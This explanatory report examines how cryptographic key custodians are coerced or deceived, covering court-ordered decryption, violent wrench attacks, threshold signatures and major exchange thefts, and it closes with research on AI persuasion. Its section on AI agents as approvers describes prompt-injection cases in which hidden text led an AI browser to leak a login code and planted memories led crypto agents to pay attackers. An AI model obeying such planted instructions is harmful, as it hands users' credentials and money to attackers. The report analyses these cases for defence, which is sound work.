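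The European Commission (2025) also promised a "technology roadmap" to identify methods of lawful access to encrypted data that preserve cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* notes that the plan did not propose a law to break encryption. The EFF, an American digital rights group, joined more than 80 organisations, companies and experts in asking the Commission to change course, and maintains that no such method exists for end-to-end encrypted messages. This is close to true by definition for any method that gives a third party people's messages without their agreement. Whether the loss of security is worth what investigators would gain is both a political and a technical question.

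### Ordering the suspect to decrypt

If no company holds the key, investigators can ask the suspect for it. In Britain, Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 makes it a crime to ignore a notice to decrypt data or hand over a key. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. Prosecutors must prove that the suspect still has the key if there is real doubt about it. In 2008 the Court of Appeal rejected an argument that such notices violate the right not to incriminate oneself, reasoning that a key, like a blood sample, exists independently of the suspect's will. The court left trial judges free to exclude evidence if using it would be unfair.

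The penalty for refusing to hand over a password works badly on people with the most to hide. A suspect who expects the data to prove a murder has a strong reason to accept the shorter sentence for refusing. In 2018 a court jailed Stephen Nicholson for 14 months for refusing to give police his Facebook password during a murder inquiry. The following year a jury convicted him of the murder, and he received a life sentence.

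American courts disagree about whether they can compel someone to provide a password. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and judges have long distinguished between surrendering the key to a strongbox, which is a physical act, and revealing the combination to a safe, which discloses the contents of the mind. The main exception, the "foregone conclusion" doctrine, applies when the government already knows what the act of producing something would reveal. If it knows that documents exist and that the suspect has them, for example, the suspect reveals nothing new by handing them over.

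Courts apply that exception to encryption in two ways. Some ask only whether the government already knows that the suspect knows the password. The highest courts of Massachusetts (2019), New Jersey (2020) and Illinois (2023) have allowed compulsion on this basis. Others ask whether the government already knows what files it will find, or doubt that the exception covers passwords. A federal appeals court in Atlanta refused to compel decryption in 2012, as did the top courts of Pennsylvania in 2019 and Indiana in 2020. Compulsion is easy under the first approach if the police can prove who uses the phone, but nearly impossible under the second unless they have already seen the contents. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the Pennsylvania and New Jersey cases.

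Fingerprints once seemed simpler, because pressing a thumb on a sensor requires no thought. A federal appeals court in California accepted that argument in 2024, in a case where officers had taken hold of the suspect's thumb. In January 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way in a case where agents had ordered a suspect to unlock a phone. It reasoned that by complying, he had shown that he controlled the phone and knew how to open it.

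A court with the power to order someone to reveal a password still cannot obtain it if that person keeps refusing. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, spent more than four years in jail for contempt after failing to decrypt two hard drives that investigators believed contained child abuse images. He said he had forgotten the passwords. In 2020, with the drives still locked, an appeals court ordered his release because the law limited such confinement to 18 months.

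## Threats and violence against key holders

Strong encryption can make violence more attractive to robbers because it closes off the alternatives. If nobody can guess a key or break into the device that stores it, coercing the owner may be the only way left to get it. In a cartoon from the webcomic xkcd, two characters plan to get past a laptop's encryption by hitting its owner with a $5 wrench, and people now call such crimes wrench attacks.

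Most of the recorded victims own cryptocurrency. Olejnik points out in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that anyone who gets the key, or the recovery phrase that can restore it, can move the money quickly without going through a bank. The records contain little about other custodians. Unlike a robber, who needs only a few minutes to send a payment, someone who forced a CA employee to issue a false certificate would need the employee to keep quiet afterwards.

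### Counting the attacks

*Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) was the first comprehensive study of threats and violence against cryptocurrency holders. The researchers counted an incident only if the attacker used force or a threat of harm to get someone's cryptocurrency or the means of access to it. They interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 attacks, and searched about 155 million posts on 37 online forums, where they found only three accounts by victims. Most of their data came from 146 news articles, in which they identified 105 attacks between December 2014 and October 2023.

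Of the attacks described in the articles, 38 were mainly burglaries, 24 kidnappings, 23 robberies and six murders. The attackers succeeded in 70 cases and failed in 29, and the articles did not give the outcome of the rest. They demanded a payment in 66 cases and a key, password or device in 30, so they more often tried to make victims use their keys than hand them over. The researchers found that experienced users were no safer than beginners, though ten interviews are weak evidence for that.

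Press reports probably miss most attacks. Victims had told the police about only two of the 11 attacks described in the interviews, partly because they feared that exposure would attract more criminals.

All but two of the articles came from a list kept by Jameson Lopp, who co-founded Casa, a company that helps customers spread their keys across several places. *Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks* (Lopp, 2025) gives a success rate of 66%, almost the same as the study's, but the agreement means little because both rely on the same list. Lopp also cites the study's 672 forum posts as a sign of how many attacks go unreported, although most of those posts only discussed the subject.

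The security company CertiK publishes figures for 2025 in its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*, and The Block's *Crypto 'wrench attacks' persist as total climbs to 52* (2026) gives CertiK's count for the following six months. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, has counted the French cases, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026).

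| Who counts | Period | Attacks | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordekian and colleagues | December 2014 to October 2023 | 105 | Almost entirely press reports |
| Lopp | All years to mid-2025 | About 225 | Relies on English-language alerts |
| CertiK | 2025 | 72, up from 41 in 2024 | Only attacks that police or victims disclosed |
| CertiK | First half of 2026 | 52, of which 39 in Europe | The same |
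| Chainalysis, France only | 2025 | 19 | Only publicly known cases |
| Chainalysis, France only | First half of 2026 | 30 | The same |

CertiK's count rose by about 40% in a year, from 37 attacks in the first half of 2025. The true numbers are higher. In late June 2026 the French interior minister said the authorities had documented more than 70 cases, while Chainalysis had found 49 since the start of 2025.

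The share of attacks that led to a payment fell from 67% in 2024 to 49% in 2025 and 26% in the first half of 2026, according to Chainalysis. The company attributes the decline to a larger and less selective wave of attackers in France. Journalists may also be reporting more failed attacks now that the subject is news, which would lower the rate even if attackers were succeeding as often as before.

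### The kidnapping of David Balland

David Balland co-founded Ledger, which makes devices that keep cryptocurrency keys out of hackers' reach, but he no longer worked there by the time he was kidnapped, according to ThePrint. Early on 21 January 2025, kidnappers took him and his partner from their home near Vierzon, in central France, and immediately separated them. They then contacted another Ledger co-founder and demanded a large ransom in cryptocurrency, according to Sifted's *Ledger founder David Balland released after kidnapping in France* (2025). CertiK puts the demand at €10 million, but it wrongly dates the kidnapping to 1 January.

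The kidnappers mutilated one of Balland's hands. According to Unchained's *Physical Attacks Are on the Rise*, they cut off a finger and sent it with the ransom demand, while CertiK reports that they sent a video. The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, confirmed that his hand was injured but gave no details.

The kidnappers received part of the ransom. GIGN, an elite unit of the French gendarmerie, negotiated with them and traced Balland's location. Officers freed him in Châteauroux on Wednesday night (Bloomberg Law, *French Crypto Startup Co-Founder Freed After Kidnapping*, 2025). The next day they found his partner tied up in a vehicle in Étampes, south of Paris. The operation involved 230 officers (Free Malaysia Today, *French police arrest 10 over crypto executive’s kidnapping*, 2025). Police detained nine men and one woman, and the authorities traced, froze and seized almost all of the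 ransom paid (Hogg, *French military police rescue co-founder of €1.3bn crypto startup Ledger*, 2025).

The kidnappers could hurt Balland to pressure someone else who could pay, so they did not need a key from him and Ledger's technology made no difference. That May, another group abducted the father of a cryptocurrency millionaire and cut off one of his fingers, and police freed him after two days, according to Fortune (2025). By early 2026, attackers were targeting relatives or acquaintances in 25% to 30% of the cases Chainalysis recorded, and in over 40% of those in France. In 2021 the share had been close to zero.

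### Duress codes

A duress code is a second PIN or password for use under threat. Depending on the system, it opens a decoy account, erases the key or silently calls for help. Clark and Hengartner (2008) noted in *Panic Passwords* that an attacker who knows a user has two passwords can demand both. One of their remedies was to have many false passwords. The real password might be five dictionary words, and any other five would raise the alarm, so the victim could keep supplying passwords without revealing the real one.

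A duress code that triggers a false response works only if the attacker cannot tell that the response is false. A bank could show a fake balance and call the police, but a cryptocurrency robber can check the public ledger within minutes to see whether the money has arrived. A code that erases the key is little better, since most owners keep a backup and an informed attacker will ask for it.

### Deniable encryption

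Other systems let the owner give a false account of what the encrypted data contains. The simplest example uses a random key as long as the message. Suppose the message is 1011 and the key is 0110. The encrypted text is

1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

If someone demands the key, the owner can choose a harmless message, such as 0010, and compute a false key that produces it:

1101 ⊕ 0010 = 1111

The false key looks as random as the real one, and decrypting 1101 with it gives 0010. *Deniable Encryption* (1997), by Canetti, Dwork and colleagues, extended the idea to public-key encryption. In one of its schemes, the sender transmits n strings for each binary digit. Some are random, and others have a hidden structure that only the recipient can detect. An odd number of structured strings means 1 and an even number means 0. To lie, the sender claims that one of the structured strings was random, which flips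 the digit. The attacker's chance of catching the lie shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so making the lie ten times harder to detect requires a message ten times as long.

Disk encryption programs such as VeraCrypt offer a cruder version called a hidden volume. The program fills the free space on an encrypted disk with random data, and the owner can put a second encrypted volume there with its own password. Someone with only the first password sees what looks like free space. But other software on the computer may reveal the hidden volume. *Defeating Encrypted and Deniable File Systems* (Czeskis, St. Hilaire and colleagues, 2008) found that Windows, Microsoft Word and a desktop search program left traces of files from hidden volumes made with TrueCrypt, VeraCrypt's predecessor.

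### Proving that nothing is left

Even a perfect hidden volume creates a problem for people who don't have one. Suppose an attacker believes there is a probability p that the victim is still hiding something worth V, and that more violence would extract it with probability q. Continuing costs the attacker c in time and risk. A purely greedy attacker continues if

p × q × V > c

If p is 20%, q is 50% and V is $1 million, the left side is $100,000. Handing over a decoy does not lower p, because victims with and without a hidden wallet would do the same thing. As the software becomes more popular, attackers have more reason to suspect everyone who uses it.

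CertiK advises owners to keep a decoy wallet with a small but plausible balance that they can surrender at once. That may satisfy an opportunist, but it can be dangerous when attackers expect more. In October 2025 kidnappers in the United Arab Emirates tortured the entrepreneur Roman Novak and his wife, Anna, in search of keys to $500 million. According to CertiK, they killed the couple when the wallets held less than they expected. Ordekian and colleagues suggest that wallet software could produce false proofs that the owner has no funds, but attackers who knew about this feature would have no reason to believe a true proof either.

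Deniability is more useful against a court that has to prove a suspect holds another key than against a robber, who needs no proof. It can also protect a secret that matters more to its owner than their own safety, such as the name of a journalist's source. The owner gains less by giving in if they can never convince the attacker that they have revealed everything.

For most people, being unable to comply is a better defence because it lowers q. If the attacker can see that the victim cannot move the money, he gains nothing from violence, however large V is.

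### Keys the owner does not know

In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012) tried to teach people a password without their noticing, so that they could not reveal it. Players of a computer game pressed one of six keys as objects reached the bottom of the screen. A secret sequence of 30 key presses kept recurring, and with practice the players got better at it than at other sequences. To log in, they played again, and the system compared their performance on the secret sequence and on unfamiliar ones. Players kept the skill for at least a week or two but could not reliably recognise fragments of the sequence.

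The sequence contained every ordered pair of different keyboard keys once, which allows about 248 billion possible sequences. An attacker cannot get the sequence by asking the owner for it, but one who knows the system can still misuse it by forcing the owner to play the game. The researchers acknowledged this and proposed the method for places such as a guarded entrance, where the attacker cannot accompany the owner.

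### Delays and keys in several places

A withdrawal delay prevents immediate payment. In two of the cases that Ordekian and colleagues studied, attackers forced victims to start a transfer, but the exchange held it for 24 hours and the victims stopped it.

The delay is less effective if the attackers are willing to wait. On 13 April 2026, four masked people entered a home in the Yonne, in central France, tied the father to a chair and demanded $400,000 in cryptocurrency, according to a statement published by the Tribunal de Paris (2026). Particle.news' *GIGN Rescues Mother and 11-Year-Old in Crypto Ransom Kidnapping Near Paris* reports that the attackers abducted the mother and the 11-year-old child after learning that the transfer would take seven days. Police freed both from a hotel about 23 hours after the break-in, and nobody paid a ransom. The delay protected the money and gave the police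 time, but it may also have prompted the kidnapping.

Owners can also require a payment to be signed with several keys kept in different places, so that no one person can make it alone. Attackers who know this may look for the other holders or, as in Balland's case, send them a ransom demand. The arrangement is strongest if the other holders cannot approve a large payment quickly even when they want to.

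Shops and banks deter robbers with signs saying that staff cannot open the time-locked safe. A private owner cannot easily do the same, because a sign would reveal that there was something to steal.

### What violence costs an attacker

Attackers who use force have to be present, and their risk grows the longer they stay. Chainalysis says kidnappings take considerable planning and expose the attackers for longer than home invasions do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026).

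Attacks on key holders and their families can yield little money. In July 2023, intruders in Élancourt, near Paris, tied up the 56-year-old mother of a New York bitcoin executive and demanded €10 million from her son. They left with about €30,000. *10 millions réclamés, une mère menacée d'être décapitée* (Laamoudi, 2026) reports that four men now face trial. Split equally, the money would have come to about €7,500 each. Investigators used security cameras, phone records and traces in the flat, reportedly including DNA on a bottle of detergent.

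The man accused of ordering that attack is in prison in Morocco, where a court sentenced him in May 2026 to 25 years for other crimes linked to a kidnapping network. Organisers often stay far from the scene, which protects them from some of the danger, but somebody still has to go to each victim's home. In September 2026, French gendarmes arrested four people over another series of attacks, and they suspect three of them of directing it from prison cells through social media (Loupia, 2026, *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d’enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies*).

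Finding more potential victims is much easier than attacking more of them. Chainalysis thinks the most likely cause of the wave of attacks in France is a tax official accused of stealing and selling files on wealthy cryptocurrency holders in 2024. One stolen file can supply hundreds of addresses, but attacking twice as many of them takes roughly twice as many crews. Each crew can be caught and may identify whoever hired it. By mid-2026 the French authorities had made about 200 arrests and were holding 75 suspects in pretrial detention.

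### Threats made from a distance

Blackmailers can threaten key holders from a distance. The people Ordekian and colleagues interviewed described six cases of blackmail or verbal abuse, twice as many as the researchers found in the news articles. Some of the blackmailers were former friends or partners, and others were strangers who claimed to have intimate pictures.

Strangers can email such threats by the million. Paquet-Clouston, Romiti and colleagues (2019), in *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, studied 4.3 million emails that threatened to expose recipients' sexual secrets unless they paid in bitcoin, and traced at least $1.3 million in payments over 11 months. The senders needed no crew and faced little risk during the crime, but they could not see whether a victim was frightened or stop one from calling the police.

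A blackmailer with a real secret is more dangerous, but has to discover something damaging about each custodian. The blackmailer also can't prove that every copy of a photograph has been deleted, just as the owner of an encrypted disk can't prove that it has no hidden volume. Victims therefore have less reason to give in, but those who do remain exposed to further demands. This could matter more for a CA employee than for a private owner, because an employee who approves one false certificate under threat gives the blackmailer a second secret and can keep approving more during normal work. Employers can weaken the blackmailer's hold by promising not to punish staff who report a threat promptly.

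Threats of violence are harder to make believable from far away. CertiK expects criminals to use fake video calls that appear to show a kidnapped child or spouse, but its report gives no count of such cases. Calling the relative's own phone before paying will often expose the lie.

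## Dividing control of a key among several people

Dividing control of a key helps against almost every kind of attack on custodians, because someone who blackmails, bribes, deceives or kidnaps one key holder gains little if that person cannot use the key alone. Thieves have still got past such arrangements in some of the largest cryptocurrency thefts, usually by attacking something that all the holders relied on.

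### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir's method puts the whole key on one machine whenever the holders combine their shares. With a threshold signature, each holder instead uses their own share to compute part of a signature. Adding the parts gives an ordinary signature, and nobody ever computes the key.

The method is easiest to follow with Schnorr signatures, a common type. The signer picks a fresh random number r and computes c, a hash of the message and a public value derived from r. If the private key is x, the main part of the signature is

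s = r + c × x

In the earlier example of Shamir's method, the secret was 7, the arithmetic was modulo 11, and the first two holders had the shares 10 and 2. Doubling the first share and subtracting the second gives the secret, since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The holders can sign without ever doing that sum. Suppose that c is 4 and that they privately pick the random numbers 5 and 9:

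first holder: 5 + 4 × (2 × 10) = 85, which is 8
second holder: 9 + 4 × (−2) = 1
signature: 8 + 1 = 9

Someone who knew the whole key would have used r = 5 + 9 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11, and got 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which is also 9. The first holder reveals only the 8, and others can learn nothing about the share from it because the 5 stays secret.

Real schemes use very large numbers and add precautions against a holder who chooses a random number after seeing the others' contributions. Similar but more complicated methods exist for the signatures that CAs use. The holders can also create the key jointly, so that it never exists in one place, even at the start. They can later refresh their shares without changing the public key, and a thief cannot combine a share stolen before the refresh with one stolen after it.

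Many cryptocurrency owners use a simpler arrangement called multisignature, or multisig. Each person has a separate key, and the wallet releases money only when it receives enough valid signatures.

### The arithmetic of collusion

Suppose an attacker has the same chance p of winning over each of n holders, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least k of them is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

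where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For a 3-of-7 scheme with p = 5%, it is quicker to subtract the chances of getting none, one or two:

1 − 0.698 − 0.257 − 0.041 = 0.004, or 0.4%

| | One holder | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets control, if each holder has a 5% chance of giving in | 5% | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.0006% |
| Attacker gets control, if each holder has a 30% chance of giving in | 30% | 35% | 13% | 3% |
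| Owners are locked out, if each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share | 5% | 0.0006% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

If an attacker has an independent 30% chance of obtaining each holder's share, a 3-of-7 scheme is less secure than a single keyholder, because the attacker can try seven people and needs only three to give in. The scheme is safer than a single keyholder only when that chance is below about 26%. Requiring five shares instead of three lowers the attacker's chance of success to 3% in the 30% case, but losing any three shares then makes the key unrecoverable.

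If an attacker's chance of persuading each holder rose from 5% to 30%, the attacker would be more than 90 times as likely to get a 3-of-7 key. Threshold schemes greatly magnify the advantage of holders who are hard to persuade, but that advantage shrinks just as fast when holders become easier to persuade.

These figures assume that the attacker can keep trying after a refusal. If the first person to refuse always raises the alarm and the others then stop cooperating, the attacker must succeed with the first three people they approach. At 30% each, the chance is 0.3³, or 2.7%, instead of 35%. Getting holders to report approaches may protect the key as well as requiring two more signatures would, without increasing the danger of a lockout.

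### Nine signatures, one company

In March 2022 thieves stole cryptocurrency worth roughly $600 million from Ronin, a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a dollar-linked coin. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the game's maker, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the nine. The attackers phished one Sky Mavis employee and used that person's access to reach all four.

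They got the fifth signature through an old permission. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, an affiliated organisation called the Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the access.

If nine independent holders each had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least five failing would be about one in 30,000. At Ronin a single company's failure was enough, so the chance on the same assumption was 5%, about 1,500 times as high. Revoking the old permission would have forced the attackers to compromise one of the other five validators as well, reducing the chance to about 1.1%.

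Ronin raised the number of validators to 11 and set a long-term goal of more than 100. The swap service Chainflip already had 150. As White explains in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, each validator held part of a key, at least 100 had to cooperate to sign, and the network replaced the key every three days. If each validator had an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance of at least 100 failing would be less than one in a billion billion.

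On 21 November 2026 a thief used valid signatures to take about $12.6 million from Chainflip. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the network never requested the signatures and that the attacker produced them elsewhere from stolen key shares. The attacker had registered as a candidate validator the day before, which was enough to open connections to the existing validators. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* relays the company's explanation that the attacker then exploited a flaw in a networking library used by the validator software and copied the shares. Chainflip has not confirmed every step, but the explanation is plausible. A single flaw can expose every validator that runs the same software, and replacing the key every three days was too slow to help because the attacker needed less than 20 hours.

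### One screen for every signer

The key holders at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, had separate keys, and probably none of them was dishonest. On 21 February 2025, at least three of them approved what looked like a routine transfer, and the exchange lost about $1.5 billion.

All the signers relied on a web page from an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}, to prepare and display transactions. The attackers had altered the page to target Bybit while working normally for everyone else. Rivas, Santos and Sanz explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025) that when Bybit's signers opened a transfer, the page sent their wallets a different request. Their genuine signatures on that request gave the attackers control of the exchange's funds.

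The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) traces the alteration to one Safe developer's laptop. The attackers compromised it on 4 February, probably by tricking the developer into downloading a project. They then hijacked the developer's cloud login sessions, which got them past the second login factor. So they had to trick only one person, who did not work for Bybit and held none of its keys.

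A small change to the formula accounts for this. Let u be the chance that an attacker takes over something all the holders depend on, and let P be the chance of winning over enough of them separately. The total risk is

u + (1 − u) × P

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single event compromises enough holders at once, and each holder otherwise has a 5% chance of giving in independently. The total chance of compromise is then 1.4% if any three of seven holders can use the key, and 1.0% if five are needed. Adding more holders can't bring it below 1%. Choosing holders with different employers, devices and software is more useful. Spreading them across several countries also makes it harder for one court to compel enough of them.

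### Independent displays and time delays

A signing device with its own screen can protect its owner from a compromised computer only if the owner understands what the screen shows. Rivas and colleagues compared the genuine and false Bybit requests and found them easy to confuse, because the important part was a long string of code. Some devices cannot show even that string, so their owners have to sign without seeing it. Bybit had also made a legitimate transaction of a similar form in January, so a signer who noticed the false request's unusual type might still have accepted it.

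Rivas and colleagues fault the signers for not checking, but also argue that a simpler wallet would have been safer. A wallet that could only make ordinary transfers would have no command for replacing its own rules, and the device could show the amount and destination in plain words. This seems better than asking people to read code carefully.

They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against a set of rules. But the attackers sent the signed Bybit transaction to the blockchain themselves, so they could have bypassed a service that only watched Bybit's own systems. To block the theft, the service would need to be one of the required signers and get its information from somewhere other than the Safe page. The comparison of hashes at ICANN's key ceremonies follows the same principle.

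A time delay gives people a chance to catch a mistake after they have signed. Drift, a trading platform, had no such delay when it lost about $280 million in April 2026. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) takes that figure from the project itself. The security company BlockSec concluded that the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two of the five members of Drift's security council to sign transactions in advance, then held the signatures until the attack. Two signatures were enough, and Blockaid, which sells a competing safeguard, reports that the council's decisions took effect immediately. Even a one-day delay would have let the other three members see that control of the platform was about to change hands.

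Someone has to be watching, though, and able to cancel. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. It discovered the Ronin theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*. At Chainflip, an automated warning appeared eight minutes after the first bitcoin left. It went to an internal channel without alerting anyone directly, because staff were still testing the monitor and it had a history of false alarms. The thief emptied the Ethereum vault 22 minutes after the warning, and a team member raised the alarm half an hour after that. Hours later, while the network was paused and new keys were in use, the thief used the old key to take another 10 bitcoin.

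Delays also hold up legitimate work. Customers of an exchange expect withdrawals within minutes, and a website whose certificate is about to expire cannot always wait a day for a new one. Owners can reserve the delay for unusually large payments and for changes to the rules, such as who may sign.

### Public logs of key use

Certificate Transparency logs the certificates that CAs issue, and other uses of keys could be logged in the same way. The people who share a key would refuse to contribute their part of a signature or decryption until the request appeared in a public log. This would be especially valuable for decryption, which otherwise leaves no public trace. If one person holds a decryption key, outsiders have to trust that person to record each use. With a threshold scheme, if enough holders insist on a log entry before they help, the others cannot decrypt without one.

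Blockchains already record every payment publicly, but this has not prevented thefts. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) found that the thieves had prepared for about 37 hours on public blockchains. Their last rehearsal, about four hours before the theft, used the same code they later ran against Binance. Anyone could have seen it, but there was little reason to look because it involved only a few dollars in the thieves' own wallets.

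The public record helped afterwards. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the money by 3 November. That is about 45% of the total, and the thieves could still move most of the rest.

### Machines that approve payments

The Binance wallet at the centre of the theft had made 18.9 million outgoing payments. No committee could have checked each one, so the exchange let software sign them without human approval. This removed payment approvers as an obvious target for bribery and violence, but the attackers went after the people who could change the software.

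*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's account of the theft. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a malicious copy of a programming tool. Binance replaced his computer and credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did. In September they arranged fake job interviews with another engineer, who downloaded an "assignment" onto his work computer. From there they used an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet developers, one of them the engineer from June. His computer held a token for deploying software. On 29 October the attackers used it to run their own program, which sent the signing service instructions to pay them.

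The thieves did not need to extract a key, because the service signed payments as well as a standing permission that let their program move about $2.5 billion from one wallet in a single transaction. Donnelly notes that changing the wallet's key would not have cancelled that permission. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that Binance admitted it lost valuable time because it had to devise procedures for revoking authorisations during the attack. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, which investigators had also linked to the Bybit theft. North Korea denied involvement.

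The engineer with the deployment token could not sign a payment as part of his normal work. He was still a custodian, because he could use the token to make the system misuse its keys without extracting them.

Automated certificate issuance has a similar weakness. A program that tests control of a domain cannot be bribed, but Let's Encrypt's system kept issuing certificates to the registry hijackers because nobody had programmed it to detect that the attacks were related.

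Attested hardware is meant to show outsiders which program is using a key. A chip computes a hash of the program it is running and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Other machines can then refuse to release secrets unless the hash matches an approved version. This stops an engineer from quietly substituting a different program, but everyone now depends on the manufacturer, on whoever approves new versions, and on the physical security of the chip. In October 2025 researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to read secrets from Intel and AMD servers of this kind, including some of the keys that sign the hashes. The attack required physical access to the server, so the people who run the data centre remain custodians too.

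### AI agents as approvers

An AI agent could examine each request and notice something odd that a fixed rule would miss. But language models take in their instructions and the material they work on as the same kind of text, so an attacker can plant instructions in a document the agent has to read, which is known as prompt injection.

In August 2025 the browser maker Brave demonstrated an attack on Comet, an AI browser from the company Perplexity. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page that contained hidden instructions in a comment. Comet followed them, fetched a one-time login code from the user's email and posted it as a reply. That year, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere also planted false memories in AI agents built to manage cryptocurrency. When a user later asked such an agent to make a payment, it sent the money to the attackers' address.

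Both were demonstrations by researchers, but attackers have begun to exploit AI systems that control accounts, as in the Instagram takeovers through Meta's AI. The Binance case is weaker evidence of attackers manipulating an AI through text, because the company's phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling", could equally describe intruders who used the tool's existing access. The case still shows that an AI tool connected to many employees' computers can let an attacker move between them.

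A large public competition in 2025 gives a rough idea of how often attempts to manipulate AI agents succeed. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents, and more than 60,000 of them, or about one in 30, made an agent break its rules. Newer models resist better, but an attacker can try again in ways that would alarm a human approver, and may be able to practise privately on the same model. If each attempt independently had a one in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

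Adding more AI approvers helps only if they make different mistakes. Seven copies of one model, given the same request, are likely to make the same one. If a planted text has a 5% chance of fooling one copy, its chance of fooling at least three of the seven could be close to 5%, rather than the 0.4% it would be if their errors were independent. Models from different companies would be better, although a text that fools one often fools others.

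Limits outside the model are more dependable. In August 2026 Binance launched a service that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade from customers' accounts. According to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss* (2026), the service has no built-in loss limits, so customers are left to set limits on a separate subaccount. An agent confined to a subaccount with $100 in it cannot lose the rest of the customer's money, whatever text it reads.

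The people who can change those limits, and those who write and install the software, then become the custodians. Automation can still be an improvement, because software changes far less often than an exchange makes payments. A company can require several people to approve each change, wait a day before installing it and publish a record, none of which would be practical for millions of withdrawals. Each approver would need to build the program from its source code on a separate computer and compare the result with the others'. If they all relied on one build server, an intruder there could show them harmless code and install something else, much as Bybit's signers were deceived through the Safe page.

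## What is known about AI persuasion and large-scale deception

Threshold schemes and second approvals protect a key well only while each holder is hard to persuade, so an AI that made attackers much more persuasive could undo much of that protection. But persuasion covers different tasks, such as changing someone's opinion, getting an employee to break a procedure and keeping up hundreds of false relationships, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. Researchers have measured opinion change in tens of thousands of people, while evidence on the other two tasks comes from smaller experiments, fraud cases and reports by AI companies.

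### Debates, quizzes and political chats

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold written debates of about ten minutes on topics such as school uniforms, against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time. Without them, its lead was too small to rule out chance. The researchers concluded that the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive, but in *Author Correction* (2026) they reported a calculation error and withdrew that conclusion.

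Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with money at stake in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants earned rewards for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a persuader in a chat window argued for the right or the wrong answer. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. People who took the quiz alone got 30% of the answers wrong. That figure rose to 38% when a human argued for the wrong answer and 45% when Claude did. The participants knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

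Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point per question. People who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments followed its later advice 60% of the time, down from 73%. Human persuaders had no such drop.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with the toughest human opponents AI has faced so far. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

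| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Two sessions with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
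| AI models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | A prompt telling them to supply information | About 13 |

No individual human persuader reliably did better than the AI average. Earlier comparisons had mixed results, which *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes largely to differences in context. The 2026 experiments show that AI is more persuasive than humans in written conversations about policy.

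Five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That decline would be a serious drawback in an election campaign, but an attacker may need a custodian to believe something for only a few minutes.

### What makes AI persuasive

The AI models were more persuasive mainly because they supplied more information. A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further opinion shift of about 0.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

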